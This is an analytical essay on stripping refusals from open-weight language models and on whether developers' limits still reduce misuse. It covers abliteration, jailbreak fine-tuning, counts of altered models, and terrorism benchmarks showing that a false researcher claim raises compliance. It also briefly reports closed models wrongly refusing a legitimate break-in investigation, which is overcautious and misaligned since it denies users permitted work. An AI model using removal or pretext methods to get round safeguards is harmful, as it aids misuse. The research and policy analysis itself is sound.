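# Removing refusals from open-weight models, and whether developers' limits on ideological range still matter

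## What developers limit, and what can be undone once weights are public

Companies that build large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, train them to decline certain requests and to handle contested political questions in a particular way. Some companies keep the model on their own servers and sell access to it, while others publish it. Anyone who downloads a published model can alter it so that it stops declining requests, or retrain it towards another outlook, and people have put thousands of these altered versions online. This complicates an older argument about how far a developer should limit the views its model expresses.

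### Pretraining and post-training

A model's behaviour comes from its weights, a very large set of numbers it uses to predict the text that follows its input. Developers set the weights in two stages. In the first, pretraining, the model processes an enormous amount of text while an algorithm keeps adjusting the weights so that the model gives a higher probability to the token (a word or piece of a word) that comes next. The resulting model can continue almost any text, but it is a poor assistant.

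Post-training turns a base model into an assistant and gives it its manner, most of its refusals and part of its outlook. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (Lin, 2026) describes the two standard forms. In instruction tuning, the model learns from pairs of requests and good responses. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people judge the model's answers, and training pushes the model towards the kind they prefer. According to *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, an NPR report carried by WXXI News, large numbers of workers teach the big companies' models when and how to decline. Some harmful requests still get through, and users complain that the models refuse harmless ones.

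Post-training changes the same weights that hold a model's knowledge and skills, and the pretrained model was never neutral, since its text already carried the norms and omissions of the people who wrote it. Lin lists the idea of post-training as a removable filter on a neutral model among the misconceptions of the title. Anthropic describes a related effect in *Claude’s Constitution*, which sets out the values and conduct the company wants from its models. It says that training on even a narrow behaviour often has broad effects on the model's understanding of what it is. Its example is that training a model to recommend professional help whenever a conversation turns emotional might teach it that protecting itself matters more than the person it is talking to. If that is right, a developer who trains a model to decline some political requests may also change how it answers the ones it accepts,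 and a person who later removes the refusals does not get the pretrained model back.

### Open-weight and closed models

An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and alter. A closed model stays with its developer, and people can use it only through the developer's app or API (the channel through which other companies' software sends requests to the model). Claude, Google's Gemini and OpenAI's ChatGPT are closed. The Chinese companies Alibaba and DeepSeek publish open-weight models, and some companies offer both kinds. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) record that in August 2025 the company released two open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, for teams that want to run and customise a model on their own infrastructure.

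In a closed service, the developer builds several other layers around the model's weights. Someone who only downloads the weights of a model does not get most of these layers.

| Layer | What it does | What happens once the weights are public |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Hold the refusals, manner and stances that training produced | They travel with the download, and the new holder can change them |
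| System prompt | Gives the model standing instructions before the conversation starts | The new holder writes another, or none |
| Input and output filters | Check requests and answers, and block or overwrite some of them | They stay on the developer's servers |
| Account monitoring | Logs use, so that the developer can spot patterns and cut a customer off | It ends, because the model can run on a private computer with no internet connection |

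Some of the censorship in DeepSeek's R1 comes from server-side filters, and some is in the model's weights. Lin recounts that in the company's official app, the filters check both prompts and answers, and interrupt or overwrite responses about the 1989 Tiananmen protests or the political status of Taiwan. Downloading R1 avoids the filters but not the censorship in the weights. Independent groups have since worked on removing that too, some by retraining R1 on factual answers to the questions it used to avoid, others by finding and removing the parameters most associated with censorship. They report that the resulting models answer politically sensitive questions and keep most of their reasoning ability. Lin concludes that the censorship was a substantial but partly editable component of what the model had learned.

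When a closed product such as ChatGPT declines a request, the refusal might come from the model's weights or from a filter, and people outside the company usually cannot tell which. This makes comparisons between a closed product and an altered open-weight model harder to interpret, because the two differ in several layers at once.

### Refusal, default and range

People arguing about "censored" models often conflate things that a developer controls separately. One is the default, which is what a model does when the user has not asked for anything different. For example, a chatbot asked to summarize a new immigration bill, with no slant specified, might give an even account of what supporters and opponents think. Another is the model's stance, which is the position it takes on a contested question when it does answer. If the summary favored one side, that would be the model's stance.

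Next she asks for a rally speech against the bill, with no concessions to the other side. Because she has asked for something other than the default, the response now depends on the range limit, the developer's bound on the views or values a model will express even when asked. If that limit allows one-sided advocacy, the model will write the speech.

Then she asks for a speech in praise of an armed movement that attacks officials who enforce the bill. Many developers place such a speech outside the limit, and the model refuses to write it. Refusal is one way to enforce a limit on ideological range, though the two are easily confused. A model can also enforce the limit by writing a tepid speech or adding the other side's case to it. Many refusals, such as the refusal to explain how to make explosives, have nothing to do with anyone's views.

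What an alteration can be expected to change depends on which behavior it targets. Someone who complains that a chatbot's summaries lean left is objecting to its default stance. A method that only stops the model from refusing requests isn't designed to change that stance, though it might in practice.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic allow on paper

On 29 October 2026, OpenAI revised its Model Spec, the published description of how it wants its models to behave. The new text has five headline values, and CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that the company treats one of them, faithfulness to human intent, as the foundation of the rest. The rules for settling conflicts changed much less. The blogger thezvi compared the two versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found the red lines unchanged and the chain of command fundamentally the same.

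That chain sorts every instruction by authority. As OpenAI (2025) set it out in the version of October 2025, there are five levels:

- Root rules come only from the Spec itself, and nobody can override them in a conversation.
- System rules come from OpenAI, which can vary them by product or by the user's age.
- Developer instructions come from the companies that build on the API.
- User instructions come from the person typing. The Spec also contains defaults at this level, which a user or developer can override by saying so explicitly.
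- Guidelines are the weakest defaults, and context alone can displace them. A user who asks for a realistic pirate has implicitly lifted the guideline against swearing.

Political neutrality is at the fourth level. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, the same blogger's earlier post on a previous version, lists two user-level rules: assume an objective point of view, and present perspectives from any point of an opinion spectrum. The October 2026 revision dropped most of the detailed guidance on style but kept objectivity as one of its firmer defaults, according to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026). Users and developers may explicitly ask for a given perspective, but the model should not infer such a request from what they seem to want to hear.

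One of the new examples, quoted by thezvi, applies this to a user who said in an earlier conversation that he is a committed Democrat and now asks about a Supreme Court decision on deference to federal agencies. The good answer covers what supporters and critics think of the decision, while the bad one simply says that the conservative majority has made it harder for agencies to do their jobs. In its red lines, OpenAI also commits that personalisation in its own consumer products will never override anything above the guideline level, and objectivity is above that level. So the user with the immigration bill should get an even summary whatever ChatGPT remembers about her politics, and a one-sided speech if she asks for one.

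The third request is subject to rules that she cannot lift. The red lines bar any use of the models to facilitate acts of violence, terrorism or persecution, and the earlier version also prohibited contributing to extremist agendas that promote violence. A guideline in that earlier version says no topic is off limits within these bounds, so the model should answer a question about why the armed movement attracts followers. It is harder to say where explanation becomes promotion. One of thezvi's complaints about the revision is that many of its new examples have overdetermined answers and give little guidance for difficult cases, and the committed Democrat is a fairly easy case.

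Some of the red lines concern quantity more than content. OpenAI rules out using its models for targeted or scaled manipulation, or for eroding participation in civic processes. A user may request one rally speech, but presumably not ten thousand versions tailored to different voters, even though each request is of the same sort. Training the weights can do little to enforce this limit, because a model handling one conversation has no access to the others. A company that keeps logs across an account can see all the requests together.

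Anthropic uses similar layers but leaves more to judgment. Operators, the companies that build products on Claude, can give it a persona and change or restrict its defaults within Anthropic's usage policies. Users can adjust its behaviour further, within what the operator permits, and by default get slightly less latitude than operators. Claude judges an unusual instruction by whether it makes sense for a legitimately operating business, and gives less benefit of the doubt as the potential harm grows. A debating-practice site could therefore have Claude argue only one side of the immigration bill. Claude could still decline a request about the armed movement if the content would incite or promote violence. The constitution allows this even where an operator has asked for depictions of violence in fiction.

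A few hard constraints take priority over all of this, and Claude should keep to them even if someone has persuaded it that ethics requires otherwise. Anthropic's example in the summary is a ban on significant help with a bioweapons attack, which concerns a capability, not an opinion. The company also notes that the constitution covers its mainline, general-access models and that some specialised models do not fully fit it.

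These are statements of intent. Anthropic concedes that Claude's behaviour might not always match the constitution, and OpenAI said at the October revision that its current models do not yet fully reflect the Spec, according to CNA. Still, OpenAI's written policy allows a wider political range than the word "censorship" suggests. A user can get a case for nearly any position if she asks openly and the result does not serve violence, hatred of protected groups or manipulation at scale.

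### Ways of removing refusals

None of these policies binds someone who has the weights. Refusal removal is any lasting change to a model's weights that stops it from declining requests. The better-known method, persuading a chatbot with a cleverly worded prompt, leaves the weights unchanged and has to work again in each new conversation.

Abliteration removes refusals without retraining the model. While a model processes a request, its internal activity can contain a pattern (mathematically, a direction) associated with refusing, and abliteration edits that direction out of the weights. According to WXXI News, researchers at NCITE, a US counterterrorism research consortium, found that abliterated models on Hugging Face, the main public library of open-weight models, now outnumber those with refusals removed by other methods.

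An uncensored fine-tune is a model that someone has retrained on examples of compliance so that it no longer refuses. Because that person chooses the examples, the retraining can also change what the model says when it answers. The versions of R1 retrained to give factual answers about Tiananmen roughly fit this category.

Jailbreak fine-tuning is a small, cheap round of further training that undoes a model's safety training. The person doing it may only want to remove the refusals, not to make the model better or more candid.

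The developer of an open-weight model cannot detect or reverse the removal of refusals on other people's computers. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who wrote a refusal-removal tool, told NPR that he regards AI models as tools for processing and retrieving information, much like search engines, and that he objects to a "very small set of entities" deciding what is acceptable. His tool matters even to people who reject his politics. The user who asked ChatGPT for a speech for the armed movement and was refused can download an altered open-weight model and ask again, with no filter on the answer and no account to suspend. What does the closed model's limit achieve if the open copy will say anything?

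## The case that limits on closed models are symbolic

One answer is that the limit achieves nothing except to show where the company stands. The reasoning behind it, the substitution argument, has four premises:

1. Models that no longer refuse are available to anyone who looks for them.
2. Getting and running one takes little money, time or skill.
3. For the purpose at hand, such a model is nearly as good as the closed one.
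4. The people whom the limit targets will switch to it when the closed model refuses.

If all four premises hold, a limit on a closed model moves misuse elsewhere instead of reducing it. Suppose 1,000 people ask ChatGPT for propaganda on behalf of the armed movement, and it refuses them all. If 950 of them then get equally good propaganda from an open copy, the limit has stopped only 50 people, even though ChatGPT refused all 1,000. The first two premises are about supply, which researchers have measured fairly well. There is much less evidence on the other two, which are about what people lose by switching to an open model and whether they bother to switch. On what they lose, WXXI News cites an estimate that the best open models are less than a year behind the best closed ones.

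A similar argument is common in the debate about whether companies should publish weights at all. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, a 2024 paper, proposes judging open models by their marginal risk, the risk they add beyond that of existing technology, including closed models. If a scammer already has several ways to write phishing emails, one more model that writes them adds little. Under the substitution argument, a safeguard should likewise be judged by how much misuse it prevents, given the other tools available.

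The argument that limits on closed models are symbolic, even if sound, only covers what one developer's limits do while everyone else's behaviour stays the same. A company that publishes weights can point out that people trick closed models into complying anyway, while a closed developer can point to the open weights. Each can then conclude that its own safeguards make no difference, although if both dropped theirs, the difference would be large.

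### A strong and a weak version

The strong version of the claim is that limits on closed models do nothing. The weak version is that preventing deliberate misuse can't justify them, even if they are useful for other reasons. A developer who accepts only the weak version may still have several reasons to keep the limits, while one who accepts the strong version has none, except perhaps for show.

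Narayanan, Kapoor and Lazar state the weak version clearly in their 2023 essay *Model alignment protects against accidental harms, not intentional ones*. They write that alignment (here, the training that gives a model its refusals) is "pointless against adversaries who can write code or have even a small budget". These adversaries can pay someone to retrain an open model. The essay also argues that a ban on new open models would come too late, because the ones already published are good enough for disinformation and scams. Open models have improved a great deal since then.

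But Narayanan and colleagues still see some value in refusals. They credit the training with making chatbots fit to sell, since earlier models would produce bigoted text for users who hadn't asked for it, and they think it still works against casual offenders. *AI safety is not a model property*, an essay on the same website, explicitly rejects the idea that aligning models is useless. It also makes an exception for material such as AI-generated child sexual abuse images, which is harmful however it is used, so a model's refusal to produce it is important. The substitution argument may still apply here, because an altered model can produce the same material elsewhere, but the exception does give a company a reason not to produce it itself.

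*Risks and Opportunities of Open-Source Generative AI* (2024) raises a related doubt about regulation. It says it is not clear that regulating closed models stops malicious actors, who ignore the rules and can sell their own models through illicit channels. The rules might instead burden legitimate users. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) similarly distinguishes the many users who will have neither the skill nor the incentive to remove safeguards from the highly motivated malicious actors who are the main concern. It adds that these actors may be able to find weaknesses in closed models by studying similar open ones. If so, published weights would undermine the closed models' limits without anyone having to switch to an open model.

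Nobody seems to defend the strong version of this case in print. The nearest thing is a podcast episode, Latent Space's *Jailbreaking AGI*, with two hackers who call themselves Pliny the Liberator and John V. The show notes summarize the guests' view in the podcast's own words: guardrails are "security theater that punishes capability while doing nothing for real safety", and locking models down is futile when open source is right behind. According to the same notes, the guests also insist that real AI security happens at the system layer, which would include a closed developer's filters, logs and account bans. So even they seem to object mainly to the refusals trained into the weights.

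The people who strip out refusals don't seem to think the limits are purely symbolic either. Weidmann, the toolmaker, told NPR that if only the powerful have unrestricted models, this "will lock in power structure forever", WXXI News reports. That fear makes sense only if the limits hold back ordinary users. Eric Hartford, who publishes uncensored fine-tunes, argues that there should be many models with different values, which also assumes that the limits work.

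The weak version is therefore the one worth testing. Its defenders mostly have scams, malware and weapons in mind, and the argument changes somewhat when the limit is on views. The third premise becomes easier to accept, because a rally speech takes far less capability than a working cyberattack, and at least one propaganda network, CopyCop, has already moved to modified open models. But far fewer requests count as misuse. OpenAI's written policy already allows a one-sided speech on nearly any position, so the argument applies mainly to what is left, such as incitement and manipulation at scale. The weak version barely applies to users who just find the model's answers too timid, because they aren't adversaries.

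The fact that guardrails can be removed can also support a different conclusion. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Guardrails Under Test* (July 2026) reports a pilot benchmark in which almost a third of AI models' responses gave meaningful help with preparing terrorist activity, despite the guardrails. The article argues that guardrails can probably be removed from every open-weight model, and its main concern is that publishing the weights may be irreversible. On that view, companies should change how they decide what to publish, but this doesn't imply anything about whether closed models should refuse less.

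### How removal became cheap

The evidence for the second premise goes back to October 2023, when two papers reported the cost of jailbreak fine-tuning. Lermen and Rogers-Smith (2023), in *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*, undid the safety training of several open models, the largest with 70 billion parameters, for less than $200. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, did the same to a closed model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, for less than $0.20, through the fine-tuning service OpenAI offered its customers.

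The cheaper method is less worrying for a closed developer, because a company that runs a fine-tuning service can inspect the data customers upload and can shut the service down. Once somebody has downloaded the weights, the company can do neither.

The computing time needed to remove refusals also fell quickly. *Badllama 3* (2024) puts it at hundreds of GPU-hours in 2022, tens in 2023 and minutes in 2024, though the first figure is an extrapolation from a smaller model and the second comes from a private communication. (A GPU-hour is one hour's work by one of the chips used to train models.) By comparison, pretraining Llama-65B, a large model of that period, took more than 100 GPU-years, and anyone who downloads an open-weight model gets the result of that work.

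By 2026 the process was automatic. *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes*, a Financial Times report carried by the Irish Times in May, describes how FT journalists used Weidmann's tool to remove the guardrails from Meta's Llama 3.3 in less than ten minutes, without specialist hardware. Kawin Ethayarajh of the University of Chicago told the FT that this once took a more informed and persistent person and is now much easier for the average person. Noam Schwartz, who runs the AI security company Alice, told NPR that a laptop costing about $400 is enough. Alice evaluates models for AI developers, so it has some interest in the problem looking large, but the journalists' result also suggests that guardrails are easy to remove.

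Most people who want a model without refusals don't need to remove them, because someone else has already done it and posted the result. Their access depends on how many modified copies there are and how hard it is to get one running.

### Counting the altered models

The most detailed count is 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026). The company searched Hugging Face for repositories (public folders where people post models) dating from January 2024 to early March 2026. It used 55 search terms, some in Chinese and Japanese, and went through everything 15 prolific producers had posted. This produced 17,727 candidates, which OpenAI's GPT-5 sorted into five groups.

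| Group | Repositories | What it contains |
|---|---|---|
| Original uncensored models | 3,471 | Models whose safety behaviour someone has deliberately altered |
| Compressed redistributions | 8,164 | Copies of those models, repackaged to run on ordinary computers |
| Merges | 547 | Blends of an uncensored model with other models |
| Malicious datasets | 178 | Training data for removing safeguards |
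| False positives | 5,367 | Search results that didn't belong |

GPT-5 screened the candidates once. No one checked its decisions against a hand-labelled sample, and 10a Labs did not measure its error rate. It excluded 30% of the candidates, so the totals depend heavily on those decisions. The totals also count repositories, so the same weights uploaded twice are counted twice.

A label also doesn't prove that a model has lost its refusals. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025), a separate survey of 8,608 repositories, tested 20 modified models on unsafe requests. They complied 80.0% of the time on average, compared with 19.2% for unmodified models. (10a Labs cites an earlier version of the paper, which put the modified models at 74.1%.) The labels are therefore broadly accurate, but an "uncensored" model may still refuse one such request in five.

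Production jumped in November 2025, after Weidmann's tool came out. People had posted about 89 originals a month in the 22 months before, and they posted about 338 a month in the four and a half months after. Over two-fifths of all the originals in the study date from those last few months. The number of producers rose from roughly 640 to more than 1,055. The tool probably doesn't explain the whole rise, because it accounted for only a little over half of the new originals. The remaining 150 or so a month is still well above the old total, though some of these may also have been made with the tool, since a fifth of all originals carry no sign of how their makers altered them.

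Production of altered models can jump without a matching jump in demand, because when altering a model takes minutes, people will post versions that hardly anyone wants. Producers who used the tool made an average of 4.6 models each.

The finding that most supports the substitution argument is that each original has on average 2.4 compressed redistributions, mostly by people other than its maker. One producer's 192 originals led to about 1,800. Taking down an original therefore leaves its copies in place under other accounts, and in some cases on other sites. One account with 936 redistributions disappeared from Hugging Face after 10a Labs had collected its data, and 10a Labs says that downstream copies of those files persist, though it doesn't say how many. Three accounts made 52% of all the redistributions, so a platform would have more effect by acting against the copiers than against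 the makers. According to WXXI News, Weidmann is working to keep his tool available if platforms take abliterated models down.

The press figures from May 2026 are larger and harder to interpret. NPR reported that Hugging Face listed over 6,000 abliterated models, up from about 600 in 2024. That count covers only one method of removing refusals but exceeds 10a Labs' total for originals made by any method, so it very likely includes copies. The Financial Times reported Weidmann's own claims that people had used his tool to make more than 3,500 models and that these had 13 million downloads in total. His model count is about equal to the number of originals 10a Labs found up to early March across all methods, so either production kept accelerating through the spring or he counts more loosely.

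Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, counted a much higher number of uncensored models, 11,598. They started from 1,218 models they had already labelled and used a learning algorithm to infer the status of others from their ancestry, for instance whether a model was trained on data known to be uncensored. They then tested 84 at random and found that all were uncensored. But they define an uncensored model as one without proper safeguards, which includes models that never had any, such as the base model Mistral-7B-v0.1. Its 19 million downloads are the most striking usage figure in the paper, but many of them presumably came from developers who wanted a base model to build on.

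These disagreements hardly matter for the first premise. Someone who wants a model that rarely refuses can find one whether the true number is 3,000 or 12,000, and a takedown is unlikely to change that.

### Who uses them, and for what

Download counts don't show how many people use a model, because Hugging Face counts downloads by repository and not by person. As Sokhansanj points out, someone who runs a model on a fresh rented server has to download it again. Thirteen million downloads could therefore come from far fewer people, and the figure doesn't show what they did next.

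Applications are a step closer to actual use than the models themselves. 10a Labs searched GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and found 1,643 applications that include an uncensored model, recommend one or use one by default. It labelled 411 of them (25%) explicitly malicious. That label covers tools designed for hacking, fraud or malware, but also "content that specifically exploits the absence of safety guardrails", which could include a good deal of erotic fiction. It labelled the other 75% "ambiguous" and had no category for harmless applications, although 16% of all the applications are for processing documents.

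The 25% is a share of software projects, sorted by apparent purpose. It doesn't measure how much use is malicious, because a program that nobody runs counts as much as a popular one. Most of these projects look small. They average around seven stars, the bookmarks that GitHub users give to projects they like, and have about 11,600 in total. The largest group is general-purpose chatbots, at 37%, and political propaganda isn't among the categories the study names.

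The timing of the applications is some evidence against the substitution argument. New ones rose from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 a month by late 2025, and the growth sped up in mid-2025, months before the surge in altered models. The faster growth coincided with the expansion of a registry from which a program can fetch a ready-to-run model with little work. 10a Labs concludes that deployment depends more on ease of access than on the number of models. The fact that the two trends rose together is weak evidence that one caused the other, though 43% of the applications mention the registry, while 14% mention downloading from Hugging Face directly. If the conclusion is right, saving a few steps made a large difference even to people who write software, and some of the people whom a closed model refuses may well give up rather than take a similar number of extra steps.

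An altered model is easier to use when a company runs it and sells access. Such services were rare in October 2025, when Sokhansanj found only one uncensored model among the 529 on OpenRouter, a service that offers many companies' models through one API. But 10a Labs describes a commercial service that sells access to several uncensored models, one of which it commissioned from a well-known producer.

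What people do with a model on their own computer is mostly out of sight, and the evidence is anecdotal. Lin and colleagues found 32 listings related to uncensored models on three underground forums, mainly for erotic role-play, malicious code and hacking. WXXI News reports that several accounts on X said they had made pornography with abliterated models, and that someone in a pro-ISIS chat room claimed to have researched an attack with an "uncensored" AI. It also mentions legitimate uses, such as cybersecurity research and simulating terrorist attacks for the police. Much of this evidence comes from people who monitor crime and extremism, who are unlikely to come across novelists or bored teenagers using these models.

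The substitution argument depends on the share of people who switch to an altered model after a closed model refuses them, and none of these sources gives that figure. OpenAI can see in its logs that a user asked for a speech praising the armed movement and was refused, but not what she did afterwards. Hugging Face can see that somebody downloaded an altered model, but it can't tell whether they did so because of a refusal.

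## The case that friction still reduces misuse

A limit can be worth having even if people can get around it. Friction is the time, skill, money or risk that a limit adds to an unwanted use without making it impossible. People who defend limits on these grounds expect some would-be misusers to give up and others to settle for a worse tool. Simple algebra can show what the limit's value depends on, even without figures for either group.

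### What remains after a refusal

When a closed model refuses to help with some misuse, a share d of the people asking give up, a share s switch to another model, and a share b get past the limit, for instance by rewording the request, so d + s + b = 1. Those who get past the limit do as much harm as they would have done without it, while those who switch do q times as much as they would have. If the total harm without the limit is 1, the harm that remains is b + s·q. The limit prevents d + s(1 − q), which is all the harm that those who give up would have done plus the reduction in harm from those who switch.

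All the numbers in this table are invented. The second row is the example from the previous section, in which 950 of 1,000 people get equally good propaganda elsewhere.

| Case | d | s | b | q | Harm that remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The limit helps | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.60 |
| The limit is almost symbolic | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0 | 1 | 0.95 |
| The limit backfires | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 1.2 | 1.06 |

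In the first row, 70% of the people whom the model refused went ahead anyway, but the limit still prevented 40% of the harm. Of those 40 percentage points, 30 came from people giving up and 10 from the others switching to a worse tool.

Calling a limit symbolic means claiming both that d is near 0 and that q is near 1. If nobody gives up but the open model is only half as useful for the purpose, the limit still prevents half of the switchers' harm. A limit can also fail because b is near 1, but it would then fail just as badly if no company had ever published any weights.

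In the third row, q is above 1 even though open models are usually a little less capable than closed ones, because q measures harm and nobody observes what a switcher does on a private copy. A model that doesn't refuse the first request also probably won't refuse the next ten. The limit makes things worse whenever s(q − 1) is greater than d, which with the shares in the third row means whenever q is above 1.125. Driving users away therefore adds more harm when the company had been monitoring them closely.

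The effect of friction should be measured by how much harm it prevents, not how many users it deters. Suppose that 99 idle users would each do one unit of harm, and one determined user would do 100. If 33 of the idle users give up and the determined one switches to another model at no loss, the number of misusers falls by about a third, but the harm falls by only about a sixth. People who defend friction tend to have the idle users in mind, while those who call the limits symbolic tend to be thinking of the determined one.

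The account also leaves out legitimate users. In CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations*, Yacine Jernite of Hugging Face says that advanced closed models refused to help the company investigate a break-in to its servers by OpenAI's agents because they mistook the investigation for an attack. Hugging Face used Chinese open-weight models instead. If such refusals happen often, a limit could be a bad one even if it prevented 40% of misuse.

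### Small obstacles in other fields

The best-studied small obstacle is probably the UK's limit on pack sizes of paracetamol (acetaminophen in the US). In September 1998, because so many people were dying of overdoses, the UK restricted over-the-counter packs to 32 tablets in pharmacies and 16 in other shops. Anyone could get around the limit by going to a second shop, but there was some reason to think that many people wouldn't, because patients hospitalised after overdoses had often told interviewers that they had acted on impulse, with tablets already in the house.

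Gunnell, Hawton and Bennewith (2013), in *A multicentre programme of clinical and public health research*, estimated that paracetamol suicides in England and Wales over the next 11 years were 43% below the earlier trend, or 765 fewer deaths. A more cautious estimate, which assumes that deaths would not have risen without the rule, is 36%. Registrations for liver transplants were 61% below the trend, but the cautious version of that estimate was not statistically significant, and neither was the fall in actual transplants. The chapter's summary nevertheless reports 61% fewer transplants, and *Still dealing with paracetamol overdoses*, a later Scottish study, misreports this as a 61% fall in both deaths and transplants.

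The number of people coming to hospital after a paracetamol overdose does not seem to have fallen. In Oxford, the only place where the researchers had data, the average was 567 a year before the change and 602 after it. But the same group's earlier work found that people took fewer tablets. In the terms used above, few people gave up, but the attempts did less damage. This matters for AI because arguments about friction usually concentrate on d, while most of the benefit here seems to have come through q.

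Whether the rule caused the fall in deaths is disputed. *Interrupted Time-Series Analysis of Regulations to Reduce Paracetamol (Acetaminophen) Poisoning* (Morgan, Griffiths and Majeed, 2007) also found a sudden drop in paracetamol deaths, of 2.69 per million people a year. But deaths involving aspirin and antidepressants fell similarly, so the drop may have been part of a wider decline in fatal poisoning. Buckley and Gunnell (2007) replied in *Does Restricting Pack Size of Paracetamol (Acetaminophen) Reduce Suicides?* that the rule also covered aspirin, so a fall in aspirin deaths is evidence that the rule worked, and that doctors had been moving patients to antidepressants that are less dangerous in overdose. They still thought the rule had a more modest effect than its supporters had hoped, and blamed weak enforcement. In a London study three years after the change, 46% of overdose patients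 had bought tablets in a way that went against the spirit of the rule.

The 2013 analysis, which Gunnell also worked on, partly answers the objection. Deaths from other drugs fell by 25% with no sudden drop in late 1998, and allowing for that decline barely changed the estimate for paracetamol. But the sudden drop in paracetamol deaths disappears if the change is dated to January 1998, when the new packaging began to appear. Studies in Scotland found no effect on deaths. Ireland set lower limits, of 24 and 12 tablets, yet overdoses there were about as large as in England, so the added friction had no clear further benefit.

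In *Effectiveness of suicide means restriction*, Steeg, Ledden and colleagues (2025) surveyed 20 systematic reviews and concluded that the pack limits reduced hospital admissions, with mixed results for deaths. The Oxford and national figures show nearly the reverse. Steeg and colleagues also rated 12 of the 20 reviews as critically low in quality. The pack limits probably saved lives, but perhaps far fewer than 765.

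None of this measures substitution directly. Gunnell and colleagues could not tell how many people turned to another method, though suicides by all methods were falling over the period. *Association Between Means Restriction of Poison and Method-Specific Suicide Rates*, a systematic review, found that restricting one poison did not lead people to switch to equally lethal alternatives, and that where other methods did become more common, the increase tended to be partial or slow. It also cites a clearer case of switching, in which barriers on bridges were associated with 86% fewer deaths at those sites, 44% more at sites without barriers, and 28% fewer overall. If those three figures describe the same group of places, extra deaths at other sites offset roughly two in five of the deaths prevented at the barriers. Deaths still fell overall, but by only about a third of the percentage seen at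 the barriers.

Some restrictions have had much larger effects. Buckley and Gunnell mention that deaths from domestic gas fell by at least 80% when Britain replaced coal gas with natural gas. But that change removed the means from people's homes. Limits on a closed model leave the substitute available, so they are much more like the limits on pack sizes.

The analogy has two weak points. First, paracetamol overdoses are mostly impulsive. *Self-poisoning with paracetamol in England* reports that in earlier interview studies most people had planned very little and often used tablets they already had. A delay helps someone whose crisis may pass, but someone running a propaganda network will still want the propaganda after the delay. Second, a pack limit applies to every purchase, while an altered model only has to be downloaded once. So the evidence supports friction against casual and impulsive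 misuse, but has little bearing on organised misuse.

### A model's willingness to help

How much friction refusals cause depends on how readily a model refuses, and models differ enormously in this. Adam Hadley, who runs the London non-profit Tech Against Terrorism, argued in July 2026 that this willingness is the critical variable. Capability sets the upper limit on how much a model could help an attacker, and it rises with every generation, because the chemistry knowledge that helps a student would also help a bomb-maker. Within that limit, what the model provides depends on what it agrees to do, for whom and on what pretext. Developers can test this and improve it from one release to the next.

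His organisation tried to measure it with the pilot benchmark mentioned in the previous section. The researchers tested 23 open-weight models and four closed ones, and graded almost 2,500 responses. Each request was a single question in English with no follow-up, and the questions covered 26 of about 150 kinds of terrorist misuse. The user either admitted a harmful aim, gave no aim, or claimed to be a researcher. A response counted as "uplift" only if it gave more than a competent person would find by searching the web.

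Besides the headline result, that about a third of the responses gave usable help, the pilot found several patterns, which Tech Against Terrorism's *AI TERRORISM BLIND SPOT* (2026) summarises:

- Models refused outright 57% of the time. In another 15% of responses they began by refusing and then supplied the content anyway.
- Claiming to be a researcher raised compliance from 17% to 42%, although the technical content of the request was the same.
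- Models refused about 80% of questions on explosives, but only about a third of those on edged weapons, improvised chemical weapons or getting hold of firearms.
- Two abliterated models complied with 89% and 100% of requests.
- Anthropic's Claude, which is closed, and Falcon3, which is open-weight, ranked safest. Being open or closed was not the dividing line.

The two abliterated models make the averages look worse. They account for about seven of the 17 percentage points of compliance with openly harmful requests, if the overall figures include them, as they seem to, and each model was asked a similar number of questions.

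A second edition, in October 2026, was much larger. The National's *Test shows AI models likely to give advice for terrorist attacks* (2026) reports that testers put 627 requests to 134 models. Users who claimed to be terrorists got a usable answer just under 2% of the time, compared with 16.9% for those who claimed to be safety researchers. Hadley said such a model "has been made polite", not safe. The drop from the pilot's 17% to under 2% doesn't show that models improved that much in three months, because the questions, models and scoring all changed.

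These figures give a rough estimate of b. If every request that worked for the declared terrorist also worked for the self-described researcher, about 15% of the requests that failed the first time succeeded after one unsupported claim about the user's job. Someone who tries several stories would presumably do better. Bypasses at this rate weaken a limit considerably, but the limit still has a practical effect.

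The second edition also shows how much of the difference between models comes from refusals alone. Thirteen abliterated models gave usable answers to between 87% and 92% of the requests, according to BNT News' *Колко лесно могат да бъдат заобиколени защитите на изкуствения интелект срещу тероризъм?* (2026). The cleanest comparison is between Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and an abliterated copy, which had little or no knowledge that the original lacked. The original scored 97 out of 100 for safety and the copy scored about 3, CBS News reports.

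Hadley's evidence therefore supports half of the case for friction. It shows that trained refusals keep a great deal of material from a person who asks once and plainly. It doesn't show what that person does next, and the benchmark tests only whether a model provides what someone asks for, not whether anybody could act on it. Hadley is pessimistic about the next step. He describes an abliterated model on private hardware as close to an ideal terrorist technology because it is cheap, easy to use and invisible to any provider, which implies a low d and possibly a q above 1. So far, though, his organisation has found only one extremist chatbot built this way and no other evidence of terrorists using such models. Its incident tracker lists more than 30 plots and attacks in which someone used an AI tool as an assistant. Perhaps most of the people involved never bothered to switch to an abliterated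 model, although use on a private computer would be hard to spot.

### Limits that buy time

Limits on closed models can also help by delaying misusers, even if none of them gives up for good. If the best closed model can do something dangerous that no open model can do yet, a misuser it refuses has no equally good model to switch to. The limit works until open models catch up, and other people can use that time to prepare.

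*Open Questions On Open Weights*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, estimates that open models trail closed ones by about six months and says this gap has been fairly stable for several years. The essay argues that the delay would help against AI takeover because, if the closed models are safe and the open ones are dangerous, the closed ones will have six months to warn people and help them plan. On misuse by criminals, it argues that waiting for a small disaster would be better than fighting over open weights in advance, because governments rarely act on warnings but react strongly to a first disaster. The case for delay as a defence against misuse therefore needs separate support.

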